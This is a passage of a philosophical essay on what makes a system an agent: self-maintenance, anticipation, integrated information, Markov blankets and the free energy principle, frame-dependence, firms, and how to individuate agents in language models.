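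The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how an observer describes the system, just as the causal criterion depended on what counted as a change of policy. A mouse that learns to go left after the cheese moves is in Class III if the observer says its rule has changed, but in Class II if the observer treats what it learned as memory. Kagan and colleagues also draw the line inconsistently, since they put recurrent neural networks in Class III even though such a network can have fixed weights and a changing memory.

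The proposed measurements involve plotting output against input to look for memory, and checking whether the system's sensitivity and delay drift over time. They can't rule out a lookup table, because they use only inputs and outputs, which a large enough table could reproduce for as long as the experiment lasted.

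## Self-maintenance as a mark of agency

A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps a room comfortable, but if the heater breaks, only the people in the room are worse off. Some biologists and philosophers conclude that the thermostat has no goal of its own. On their view, a system has its own goals only if its continued existence depends on what it does. Like the other structural accounts, theirs requires looking inside the system, but they look for processes that keep one another going, whether or not the system has a planner or a world model.

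### Three conditions

An influential version comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009). They require three things of an agent:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of activity, and doesn't merely undergo what its surroundings do to it.
- Normativity: the system regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to norms of its own, which it can fail to meet.

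They try the conditions on five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container holds it together | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

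The individuality condition excludes collections that people group for convenience, such as a workplace made up of a desk, pen and lamp. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that some individuals must define themselves, because if every individual needed an observer to pick it out, each observer would need another, and so on without end.

It is harder to say what makes a system the source of its activity. Energy is a poor guide, as the vulture gliding down to a carcass showed. Statistics also fail, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues instead ask whether the system sometimes changes the conditions of its exchange with its surroundings. If S is the state of the system, E the state of its surroundings and Q the conditions that govern how they interact, then

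dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), under the conditions Q

Δp = H(S), for a limited time

where p is the part of Q that the system can change. The diver's muscles work for only a moment, but they exchange solid ground for free fall. The vulture passes too, because it steers with slight movements of its wings while the air carries it.

The norms are the hardest part to define exactly. Biehl, who draws on these conditions, defines entities, actions and perceptions formally but leaves the pursuit of goals undefined. David Abel and colleagues have since used the conditions to argue that agency depends on the observer's frame.

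### From self-production to a swimming bacterium

The account grew out of work in the 1970s by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell's chemical reactions make the components, including the membrane, that allow those reactions to continue. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives a minimal example, in which F is food, W is waste and M is a membrane molecule:

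A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

One full turn of this cycle consumes one food molecule and turns one A into two. If decay and leakage remove a fixed share of the molecules on each turn, the supply of A grows when that share is below half, and dwindles until the cell dies when it is above half. A membrane that leaks too much loses its contents, and one that leaks too little lets in no food. Each reaction therefore has right and wrong rates, which follow from what the cell needs to continue.

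Self-production alone doesn't make the cell an agent. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) also requires adaptivity, the ability to monitor whether conditions are getting better or worse and to respond, and Thompson (2011) adopts this requirement. A cell that carried on unchanged until its food ran out would have a need but would do nothing to meet it.

*E. coli* helps to maintain itself by moving towards sugar, which fuels the reactions that rebuild the bacterium, including the parts it swims with. It can't choose a direction, so it swims roughly straight for a short time, tumbles, and sets off again at random, but its runs last longer when the sugar concentration is rising. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second in a narrow channel, and its runs last on average 1.5 seconds up the gradient and 1 second down it. One run each way then takes it an average of 30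 micrometres up and 20 down, a gain of 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds.

Lee and McShea's bacteria scored barely above chance for persistence, but the bacterium is the standard example of an agent under the self-maintenance criterion. It qualifies because its swimming serves a need, however inefficiently, so the mouse with the poor sense of smell qualifies too.

Norms of this kind also allow for mistakes. Suppose a chemist adds a substance that triggers the bacterium's sugar receptors but that the bacterium can't digest. The bacterium swims towards the substance and starves. A utility function fitted to its movements would rank the useless substance highly, whereas this account implies that the bacterium has gone wrong by its own standard.

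The fooled bacterium may not be acting at all under the 2009 definition. Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, and they discount regulation by a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system. Receptors that respond to indigestible molecules while the cell starves look like such a subsystem. However, Barandiaran and Moreno hold that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem with some independence from the rest. The two requirements are compatible only if the subsystem is partly independent but still responds to the state of the whole cell.

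### Does a goal need something at stake?

The argument behind the account has three premises:

1. A system has goals only if there are norms by which it can succeed or fail.
2. Norms belong to a system only if something is at stake for it.
3. Something is at stake only for a precarious self-maintaining system, meaning one that would fall apart if it stopped sustaining itself.

Goals plausibly need norms, since a mouse can fail to get the cheese but a planet can't fail to follow the laws of motion. But a thermostat can also fail by the householder's standard, so the argument needs the stronger claim that the norms must be the system's own. Barandiaran and colleagues could extend their regress argument from individuals to norms by asking where the observer's norms come from. That would show only that some systems have their own norms, not that every system with goals must. Dennett would reject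 the stronger claim, because he holds that a system has whatever goals make its behaviour predictable.

Some philosophers derive biological norms from history rather than from what is at stake for the organism. On this view, a heart is supposed to pump because earlier hearts were selected for pumping. Training could give a machine norms in the same way, with nothing at stake for the machine. In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) also argues that the organisational accounts fail to specify norms. A cell will die without sugar, but that causal fact alone doesn't establish that the cell ought to get some. The philosopher Hans Jonas made that further inference by arguing that an organism exists only by continually doing something, so existing is itself its goal. But the same reasoning seems to apply to a flame, which exists only by continually burning.

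The claim that only precarious systems have anything at stake is the easiest to doubt, because an indestructible being that could feel pain would have a great deal at stake. A defender could reply that bacteria presumably feel nothing, so survival is all they have at stake, but this would support the claim only for the simplest agents.

### Flames, storms and self-sustaining reactions

In the full 2009 definition, an individual is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network is an agent if it also alters its exchange with its surroundings in a way that helps maintain some of its own processes.

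A candle flame meets the first part of the definition, because its heat vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. A forest fire seems to meet both parts, because it also dries out the wood ahead of it, changing its surroundings in a way that keeps it burning. Read literally, the definition makes the fire an agent.

Several added conditions are meant to exclude self-maintaining physical systems such as tornadoes. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, require a self-maintaining system to be differentiated, with parts that contribute in different ways. This excludes Bénard cells, the rolling patterns that form in a heated layer of liquid, because every molecule contributes in the same way. Barandiaran excludes tornadoes because they can do nothing to survive a change in the weather, but treats large rotating thunderstorms,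 which do have distinct parts, as an intermediate case.

Another condition is closure of constraints. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* defines a constraint as something that acts on a process while staying the same over the relevant period, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. Closure means that the constraints depend on and maintain one another. A candle flame lacks closure because it doesn't make the wick that constrains it. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that a merely circular process is not enough and that closure is needed, although they concede that simple self-organising systems remain controversial.

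Closure of constraints may not exclude autocatalysis, in which a set of molecules speeds up its own production. García-Valdecasas objects that such reactions meet the defining features of autopoiesis without having any purpose. If each catalyst in the set speeds up the production of another, the set seems to have closure of constraints as well.

Adaptivity excludes more systems. The chemicals react faster when there is more to react with, and the fire dries wood by burning, but neither can detect a shortage and change what it does in response. Adaptivity is therefore close to the negative feedback described in 1943, with the system's survival as the target.

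### Acting before the future arrives

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think that self-maintenance is not enough for agency. They call a system autonomous if it rebuilds its own constraints, and goal-directed if it corrects disturbances to stay viable. An agent must also adjust its exchange with its surroundings "in light of what has not yet occurred". It does so using internal states that were formed by its history and bear on what is coming. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn is preparing for a shortage, whereas an animal that eats when hungry is correcting one that already exists. Synthetic vesicles that grow, multiply and even pass on variations don't count as agents, because there is no good evidence that anything inside them anticipates the future.

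One proposed measure is how much knowing an internal state improves predictions of a system's behaviour, compared with predictions based on its present stimuli, surroundings, condition and history. Suppose that from these alone an observer has a 50% chance of predicting correctly whether a squirrel will bury a nut, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If knowing some state of its brain makes the observer right 90% of the time, the uncertainty drops to 0.47 bits, and the score is 0.53.

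This score depends on how much history the observer has. If the brain state only registers that the days are getting shorter, an observer with a full record of day lengths could infer that state, so it would add nothing. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore also call for disrupting the internal state to see whether this impairs behaviour that protects the animal's future. That test is more convincing, but they describe the whole programme as preliminary.

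Anticipation doesn't separate organisms from machines, because a heating controller can use a weather forecast to warm a house before the cold arrives. López-Díaz and Gershenson exclude such devices because their sensors and predictive models were supplied by designers. A second measure gives the proportion of a system's sensing and control parts that the system itself maintains, weighted by their importance for its survival. The controller scores 0. A person with five equally important sensing and control parts would score 0.8 if one of them were a pacemaker, even though having a pacemaker doesn't make a person less of an agent.

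### Whose goals does a machine have?

Barandiaran and colleagues leave room for agents that aren't alive, but ordinary robots don't qualify. Barandiaran points out that robots need people to design them and keep them in existence. A warehouse robot that returns to its charger does act to keep itself running. But if someone switches it off, it can sit on a shelf for years, whereas an active bacterium without food breaks down. (Some bacteria also survive for years as dormant spores, so the contrast isn't absolute.)

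van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, agree that most machines follow goals that people have prescribed. It isn't up to a Mars rover whether to explore. But their test for agency requires neither life nor consciousness. What an agent does, and the goals it forms, must depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, together with its abilities and surroundings. By this standard single-celled organisms are not agents, because they respond to light, for example, as their kind does, whatever they have individually experienced. The model agent of one account is a non-agent on the other.

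They concluded that the language models of the time weren't agents either, but thought that combining a model with a memory of its experiences and tools for acting might produce one. Such systems are now common, and the conclusion about language models alone doesn't settle whether these systems are agents.

The origin of a goal doesn't settle whose it is. A sheepdog herds sheep because breeders selected dogs that did, but herding still seems to be the dog's own goal. Defenders of the organisational view can reply that the dog, unlike the rover, has a life to sustain. This explains why the dog can have goals, but not why herding, which does little to keep it alive, is one of them. Whose goal it is may not matter much for predicting a machine, since a chess program is just as hard to beat if the goal of winning belongs to its programmer.

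### Two animats with the same behaviour

Another test of whether a machine's goals are its own is whether the machine forms a single causal whole. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) examines simulated creatures, called animats, that evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each had two sensors, two motors and up to four elements in between. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 separate populations had produced animats that never made a mistake. The description "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" fits the animats from all 13 perfectly.

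Six of the 13 animats had feedback connections. In the others, signals ran only forwards from the sensors to the motors. Albantakis compares one of each kind using integrated information theory, which is best known as a theory of consciousness. The theory gives a set of elements a score, Φ, that is above zero only if every part both constrains and is constrained by other parts of the set. A forward-only network scores 0 because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. On this theory, it is a cascade of switches and not a unified system that could have a goal. In the animat with feedback, only the two inner elements form a unified system, which doesn't include the sensors and motors.

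This conclusion depends on the theory's assumptions that a system's internal causal structure, not its behaviour, determines what it is, and that its true boundary lies where Φ is highest. The calculation also treats all the system's possible states as equally likely, including any that never occur in the animat's life. Someone who rejects these assumptions has no reason to think that the forward-only animat is less of an agent. AlphaGo's policy network is also forward-only, so it would fail too.

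Albantakis accepts that a large enough feedforward network could perform any task. Animats given a harder task that needed more memory evolved more integrated networks, which do the same work with fewer elements. As with lookup tables, structure is easier to infer when a system is small and its task is demanding. But integration is no substitute for self-maintenance. Neither animat makes or repairs its own parts, and Albantakis says both are far from having goals of their own.

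### Firms and people who give up their lives

Firms fit the 2009 definition better than robots do. Sales pay for wages, wages keep people working, and their work produces the goods the firm sells. A firm that cuts its prices when sales fall is also acting to keep itself going. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions don't mention being alive and applies them to groups and to systems that combine people with machines. Barandiaran includes governments among the systems that really have agency. Mossio and Bich, however, think closure is highly unlikely outside biology, though they allow that symbioses and ecosystems might have it.

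*Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* starts from the requirement that an agent be an individual, which is difficult to apply to a firm because its staff would survive without it. Only their jobs would end, so the network that makes up the firm must consist of activities rather than people. This also complicates the case of a delivery robot whose repairs are paid for by customers. The robot keeps running only because of what it does, but the network that sustains it includes the customers' payments and the mechanics' work, so the definition picks out the business as the agent and the robot as one of its parts.

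People who act against their own survival are a more serious problem. Barandiaran and colleagues say that norms can come from self-sustaining psychological or cultural forms of life, and that an action need only help to maintain some of the agent's processes. This accommodates a hunger striker who weakens her body to uphold a political commitment. But a soldier who throws himself on a grenade ends his commitments along with his life. Treating his act as maintenance of his army would make the army the agent, which is a boundary error if the act was his.

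The definition applies to one kind of exchange with the surroundings at a time, so a person could be an agent when eating lunch but not when jumping on a grenade. It would be easier to require only that agents be self-maintaining beings, whatever their particular acts achieve, but that is not the definition. Allowing norms from other self-sustaining patterns also counts too many things as agents. Craving leads a smoker to smoke, and smoking renews the craving. If a habit can be a self-sustaining network, each trip to buy cigarettes helps maintain it, and the smoker contains a second agent whose goal is to keep the habit going.

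## Where the agent ends: Markov blankets and the choice of frame

If a smoking habit can count as an agent inside the smoker, the agents an observer finds depend largely on how the observer divides up the world before looking for goals. Most criteria start from a system that someone has already picked out, such as a mouse or a triangle in a maze. Some researchers hope to use statistics to pick out the system. They look for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside.

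### A blanket on six variables

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to simplify reasoning with probabilities. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain them with Pearl's example of a burglar alarm. Cut down to six variables, it looks like this:

burglar → movement ← cat

movement → alarm ← power surge

alarm → neighbour calls

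A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. For movement, that means the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Someone who knows the state of all four learns nothing more about movement from the neighbour's call. In general,

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The power surge belongs to the blanket, even though surges don't make anything move, because once the alarm has sounded, learning whether there was a surge changes the probability that something moved. Suppose that movement and surges each occur on 10% of nights, independently, and that the alarm sounds if either occurs. The alarm then sounds on 19% of nights, and the probability that something moved on one of those nights is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. That probability drops to 10% if the owner learns that there was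 a surge and rises to 100% if she learns that there wasn't.

### From a blanket to a belief

The neuroscientist Karl Friston applies Markov blankets to physical systems. According to his free energy principle, we can describe anything that stays distinct from its surroundings as inferring what lies outside it. He sorts a system's variables into external, sensory, active and internal states. The sensory and active states form the blanket. For a bacterium, the sugar in the water is external, the receptors are sensory, the parts it swims with are active, and the rest of the cell's chemistry is internal.

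Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, summarise the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A thing that persists settles into a steady state, in which each of its possible states has a stable long-run probability.
2. Random disturbances keep knocking it into improbable states, so to stay in the steady state it must tend to move back towards probable ones.
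3. For each state of the blanket, there is an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Pairing the two lets each average internal state stand for a belief about the outside.
4. When the blanket changes, the average internal state changes too, as if the system were updating its belief. The active states change as if the system were acting to keep its sensations as expected.

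Suppose a device has a temperature sensor. When the sensor reads 18 degrees, the room is at 18 on average, give or take 1, and the device's internal voltage averages 36 millivolts. When the sensor reads 20, the averages are 20 degrees and 40 millivolts. On this account, 36 millivolts stands for the belief that the room is at about 18 degrees, and a rise to 40 millivolts is an inference that the room has warmed up.

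The free energy that gives the principle its name is

F = −ln p(system's own states) + D

The first term is high when the system is in an improbable state. D measures how far the belief is from the correct probabilities for the external states, and is 0 if they match.

### Does the derivation work?

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) examines Friston's 2013 version of the principle and finds gaps at several steps of the argument. One is that the literature uses two definitions of a Markov blanket. The first requires that internal and external states never influence each other directly, and the second that they are statistically independent in the long run, given the present state of the blanket. Neither definition implies the other. In one counterexample, with a single variable of each kind, the internal and external variables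 don't directly influence each other, but their correlation given the blanket's state is about 0.15.

This can happen because a blanket's present state doesn't record its past. You can't work out from the current temperature of a house's walls what it was an hour ago, yet the air indoors and the weather outside may both still reflect conditions at that time.

Friston had also argued that D must be zero because nothing the system does changes it. Biehl and colleagues reply that this shows only that D is constant, not that it is zero, and they construct systems in which D is arbitrarily large. In other systems that meet both definitions of a blanket, no belief that depends only on the internal states satisfies the equations.

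Friston and colleagues concede that the early versions left out necessary conditions. They now restrict the principle to systems that meet both definitions, and specify a pattern of influences that guarantees this. They don't consider the size of D a problem, because approximate inference allows such a gap. They also say the counterexamples don't apply, because the belief belongs to the average internal state for a given blanket state, not to whatever internal state the system happens to be in.

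Biehl and colleagues had already considered this newer version and thought it a different theory. The average internal state depends only on the blanket, so if the sensor reads 18 but the voltage happens to be 40, the belief is still "about 18 degrees". The actual voltage can't predict the room's temperature any better than the sensor does, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the inside of the device. The reply preserves a theorem about averages but gives the actual internal states little role.

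### The governor as a reasoner

Even a flawless derivation would cover far more than agents. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, show this with the Watt governor, whose weighted arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so close its valve. They treat the angle of the arms, ψ, as the governor's observation, and give the governor this model of the engine:

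ψ = x + noise

dx/dt = −α(x − ψ₀) + noise

Here x is a hidden state of the engine, ψ₀ is the angle at which the arms settle under the current load, and α sets how quickly the model expects x to return to ψ₀. If α is very large, the best estimate of x is always ψ₀. The governor then "expects" that angle whatever it observes, and the only way left to reduce its prediction error is to act on the valve. With suitable constants, minimising free energy gives

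change in engine speed per second = −sin(ψ₀) × (k/I) × (ψ − ψ₀)

where k relates the height of the arms to the engine's torque and I is the flywheel's moment of inertia. Engineers already use this equation for the engine near equilibrium. If ψ₀ is 30 degrees, k/I is 2 and the arms are 0.1 radians too wide, the engine slows by 0.1 radians per second every second, whether we call the process mechanics or inference.

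Baltieri and colleagues claim only that the governor behaves as if it were reasoning. They chose the noise levels and α themselves, partly to make the equations match, and they think it would be a category mistake to look for the model inside the machine. They add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either choice. They suggest that the asymmetry condition of Barandiaran and colleagues might provide one, but leave this to later work.

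*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) defends a distinction between the governor, which merely is a model of its surroundings from an observer's point of view, and brains, which may have a model. We are justified in saying that a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. This standard seems reasonable, but since both brains and governors can have Markov blankets, it separates them by their internal workings.

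### Boundaries on the map

Bruineberg and colleagues object to treating the Markov blanket, a tool for simplifying calculations, as a physical boundary. They call the tool a Pearl blanket and the supposed boundary a Friston blanket.

A simulation that Friston published in 2013 was central to the shift from one to the other. He let particles move in a fluid, a third of them unable to exert electrochemical forces on the others. He then mapped which particles affected which, took the eight most tightly connected ones as internal states and worked out their Markov blanket. The blanket surrounded the eight like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the particles affect only their near neighbours. They add that the map left out the mechanical forces between particles, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a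 very different map.

Their main counterexample is the knee-jerk reflex. Either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make neurons in the patient's spine fire. If the command is the internal state, the firing is one of its effects and the hammer is another cause of that effect, so the hammer belongs to the patient's blanket, just as the power surge belonged to the blanket of movement. Moving the spinal neurons inside the boundary doesn't help, because then the blanket also includes anyone who kicks the patient's leg.

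The boundary moves when the modeller adds detail. The hammer strikes a tendon, which then signals to the spine, and adding the tendon to the graph takes the hammer out of the blanket. With more detail, the blanket could consist of chemicals at the nearest synapse. To find the patient's real boundary, we would first need a reason to prefer one graph, and after that the blanket would add little.

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, criticised the distinction between the two kinds of blanket. *There is no "inference within a model"* argues that neither kind can settle the debate between internalism and externalism about the mind. Ramstead's position seems to have softened. In 2019 he and his co-authors described their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems as "ontological", but Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*,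 write that a blanket indicates only one possible way of dividing a system in two, and that the objects it picks out need not have any metaphysical significance.

### Searching data for blankets

Every particle has a Markov blanket at every moment, and so does every stretch of an unlit fuse. Beck and Ramstead therefore add a principle for choosing among blankets, which is to prefer the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

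The algorithm labels each element at each moment as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. The labels can change, so an object can move or exchange matter with its surroundings, but an element can enter or leave the object only through the boundary. A few summary variables describe each group, and the object's variables can affect the environment's only through the boundary's. The algorithm alternates between improving the labels and improving the rules of motion.

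Beck and Ramstead tested their new algorithm on Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which five hanging balls pass a swing from one end of the row to the other. An earlier method that assumed a fixed boundary always picked out the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. Its next most common answer labelled the still balls as the boundary, with the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other. People tend to see the toy in both ways too, so judging by simplicity can leave more than one good answer.

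On a simulated fuse, the best solutions labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. In a simulation of a cell-like system, the algorithm found five objects, but two of these were the membrane before and after it changed shape, and another two were an early and a late form of the nucleus. The same algorithm might count a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes as two objects.

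The method picks out objects in general, including ones that are not agents, such as flames. It also counts two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave alike, whatever is inside them, so a giant lookup table would be the same type as the agent whose behaviour it copies.

### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer has to choose more than the boundary. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four and argue that each depends on a prior choice. Together, these choices make up a frame.

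- Boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could take in every layer of its neural network or only the last few. Even the best policy can change with the boundary.
- Source of action. Kenton and colleagues' causal test depends on which variables the observer includes, as the actor-critic example showed. In some cases, one set of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't.
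- Goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20. Since some goal fits any behaviour, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals are meaningful.
- Adaptation. A policy that gives different actions in different states is adaptive if any change in output counts. If only a change in the rule counts, the same policy is fixed.

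Abel and colleagues conclude that agency itself depends on the frame, because it requires all four conditions. That doesn't quite follow. If a system had a meaningful goal only under frames in which it didn't adapt, both conditions would vary with the frame, but the system wouldn't be an agent under any frame.

### Relative but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that agency depends on a frame. Speed depends on a frame too, but a police officer who measures a car's speed relative to the road has good reason to choose that frame. Some facts, such as whether two cars collide, are the same in every frame.

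Verdicts about agency might similarly agree across frames. An observer can include a mouse's whiskers or leave them out, describe its goal as cheese or as food, and look for adaptation over an hour or a week. An ordinary mouse counts as an agent under all eight combinations. A stone counts as one only if the observer credits it with options it doesn't have or defines its goal as whatever it does.

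It is difficult to exclude such frames without assuming in advance which systems are agents. An observer could require, for instance, that the goal not concern the system's own movements and that the system could physically have taken each option. These rules exclude the stone, but the thermostat still counts as an agent if the frame includes its designers and not otherwise.

Another option is to rank frames by how well they predict, which Abel and colleagues suggest as a direction for research. They trace the idea to Dennett, who used the example of Martians to argue that even a perfect physical prediction can miss a real pattern. Such a ranking requires agreement on what to predict, as the example of ants shows.

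Suppose that each of 1,001 ants independently picks the shorter of two routes to food with probability 0.55, and that the colony then follows whichever route more of them marked. An ant's MEG, which measures how much better than chance the goal predicts its choice, is only 0.005. The colony picks the shorter route more than 99.9% of the time, so its MEG is close to the maximum of 0.69. An observer who wants to predict the colony's route should therefore treat the colony as the agent. But the ants' scores add up to about 5, so an observer who wants to predict every ant's choice does better by treating each ant as a weakly goal-directed agent. Neither frame is arbitrary, because each suits a different prediction, and an observer can use both.

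Bohr's stick causes less trouble than it seems to. If someone is feeling their way through a dark room with a stick and we swap it for one that is 20 centimetres longer, they will soon learn to stop 20 centimetres further from the wall. The distance from the tip to the wall predicts when they stop, so it is convenient to count the stick as part of the person. If they are only carrying the stick home for firewood, it isn't convenient to count it. In both cases there is one agent, and the choice of frame only changes whether the stick is part of it.

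### Firms

Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose functional test allows companies to be agents, argue that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their firm should expand only if demand will grow and the factory can cope.

| | Will demand grow? | Can the factory cope? | Should we expand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
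| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on all three questions, it contradicts itself. It can avoid this by voting only on the first two and letting the decision follow from those votes. The firm then expands, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

An observer could predict the firm's decision correctly by treating it as an agent that believes demand will grow and the factory can cope, but not by asking the directors whether to expand. The directors' votes and the voting rule explain everything, as a sceptic could point out. A mouse's neurons explain its behaviour in the same way, and few people conclude from this that the mouse does not exist.

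The firm's boundary is harder to find than its beliefs. Nearly everyone who works there also talks to outsiders, so a Markov blanket around the firm would include most of the staff and leave hardly anyone inside. Contractors make the boundary even harder to find. For a firm, the rules that turn votes into decisions identify the agent better than any boundary between people.

### What is the agent in a language model?

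With a language model, frames can disagree about how many agents there are. There are at least four candidates.

| Candidate | Reason to treat it as the agent | What this frame misses |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Habits from training can recur whatever the instructions | Goals that come from the instructions |
| One conversation | The same weights behave differently after a different history | Habits shared by all conversations |
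| The character portrayed | Its goals predict what it will say | The limits of the network behind it |
| The model with its tools | The surrounding software affects whether it finishes a task | Which component caused a failure |

The weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. The same weights can be used to bargain for the buyer in one conversation and for the seller in another, so neither goal belongs to the weights. Some habits do seem to belong to them. In Arghal and colleagues' 2026 grid experiments, for example, the model fetched useless keys, which an observer would not have predicted from the instructions alone.

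Other behaviour depends on the conversation. *Inherited Goal Drift* reports that text a model had just read could make it drift from its goal without any change to its weights, so a forecast of its behaviour has to take the conversation history into account.

A conversation also has an unusually clean Markov blanket. With the weights fixed, the network's internal activity depends on the user only through the text so far, so the text screens the network off from anything the user is thinking but hasn't typed. But the keys and display of a pocket calculator screen off its circuits in the same way, so having such a blanket isn't evidence that a system is an agent.

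This blanket also doesn't separate the characters within a conversation. If a user asks for a scene between a burglar and a detective, the burglar's goal predicts one set of lines and the detective's goal predicts the other, though a single network produces both. The characters still depend on that network, since a fictional grandmaster can't play chess any better than the network can. If an agent has to act on its surroundings, an assistant character that can act on the world through email has a much better claim to be one than the burglar, who affects nothing outside the text.

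For long tasks, the best unit to treat as the agent is often the model together with its software. In some of Cai and colleagues' tests, agents finished nothing without software to track the remaining work, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* places part of such an agent's world model outside the network. If the agent includes this software, text that passes between the network and its tools is inside the agent, though it would be part of the boundary around the network alone.

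Swapping one component at a time can show which frame suits a given question. Suppose two models finish 0% and 5% of their tasks with plain software, and 40% and 45% with software that tracks their progress. Changing the software adds 40 percentage points and changing the model adds 5, so forecasting whether a task will get done requires a frame that includes the software. The model's weights matter more for forecasting whether the habit of fetching useless keys will appear in a different product.

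These experiments don't settle how many agents there are. When one model is holding ten thousand conversations, there is one agent if the weights are the agent, ten thousand if each conversation is an agent, and possibly more if characters count. Each frame may predict well what it is suited to predict, but the frames imply different answers about whether closing one conversation ends an agent or only stops one of the things an agent was doing.
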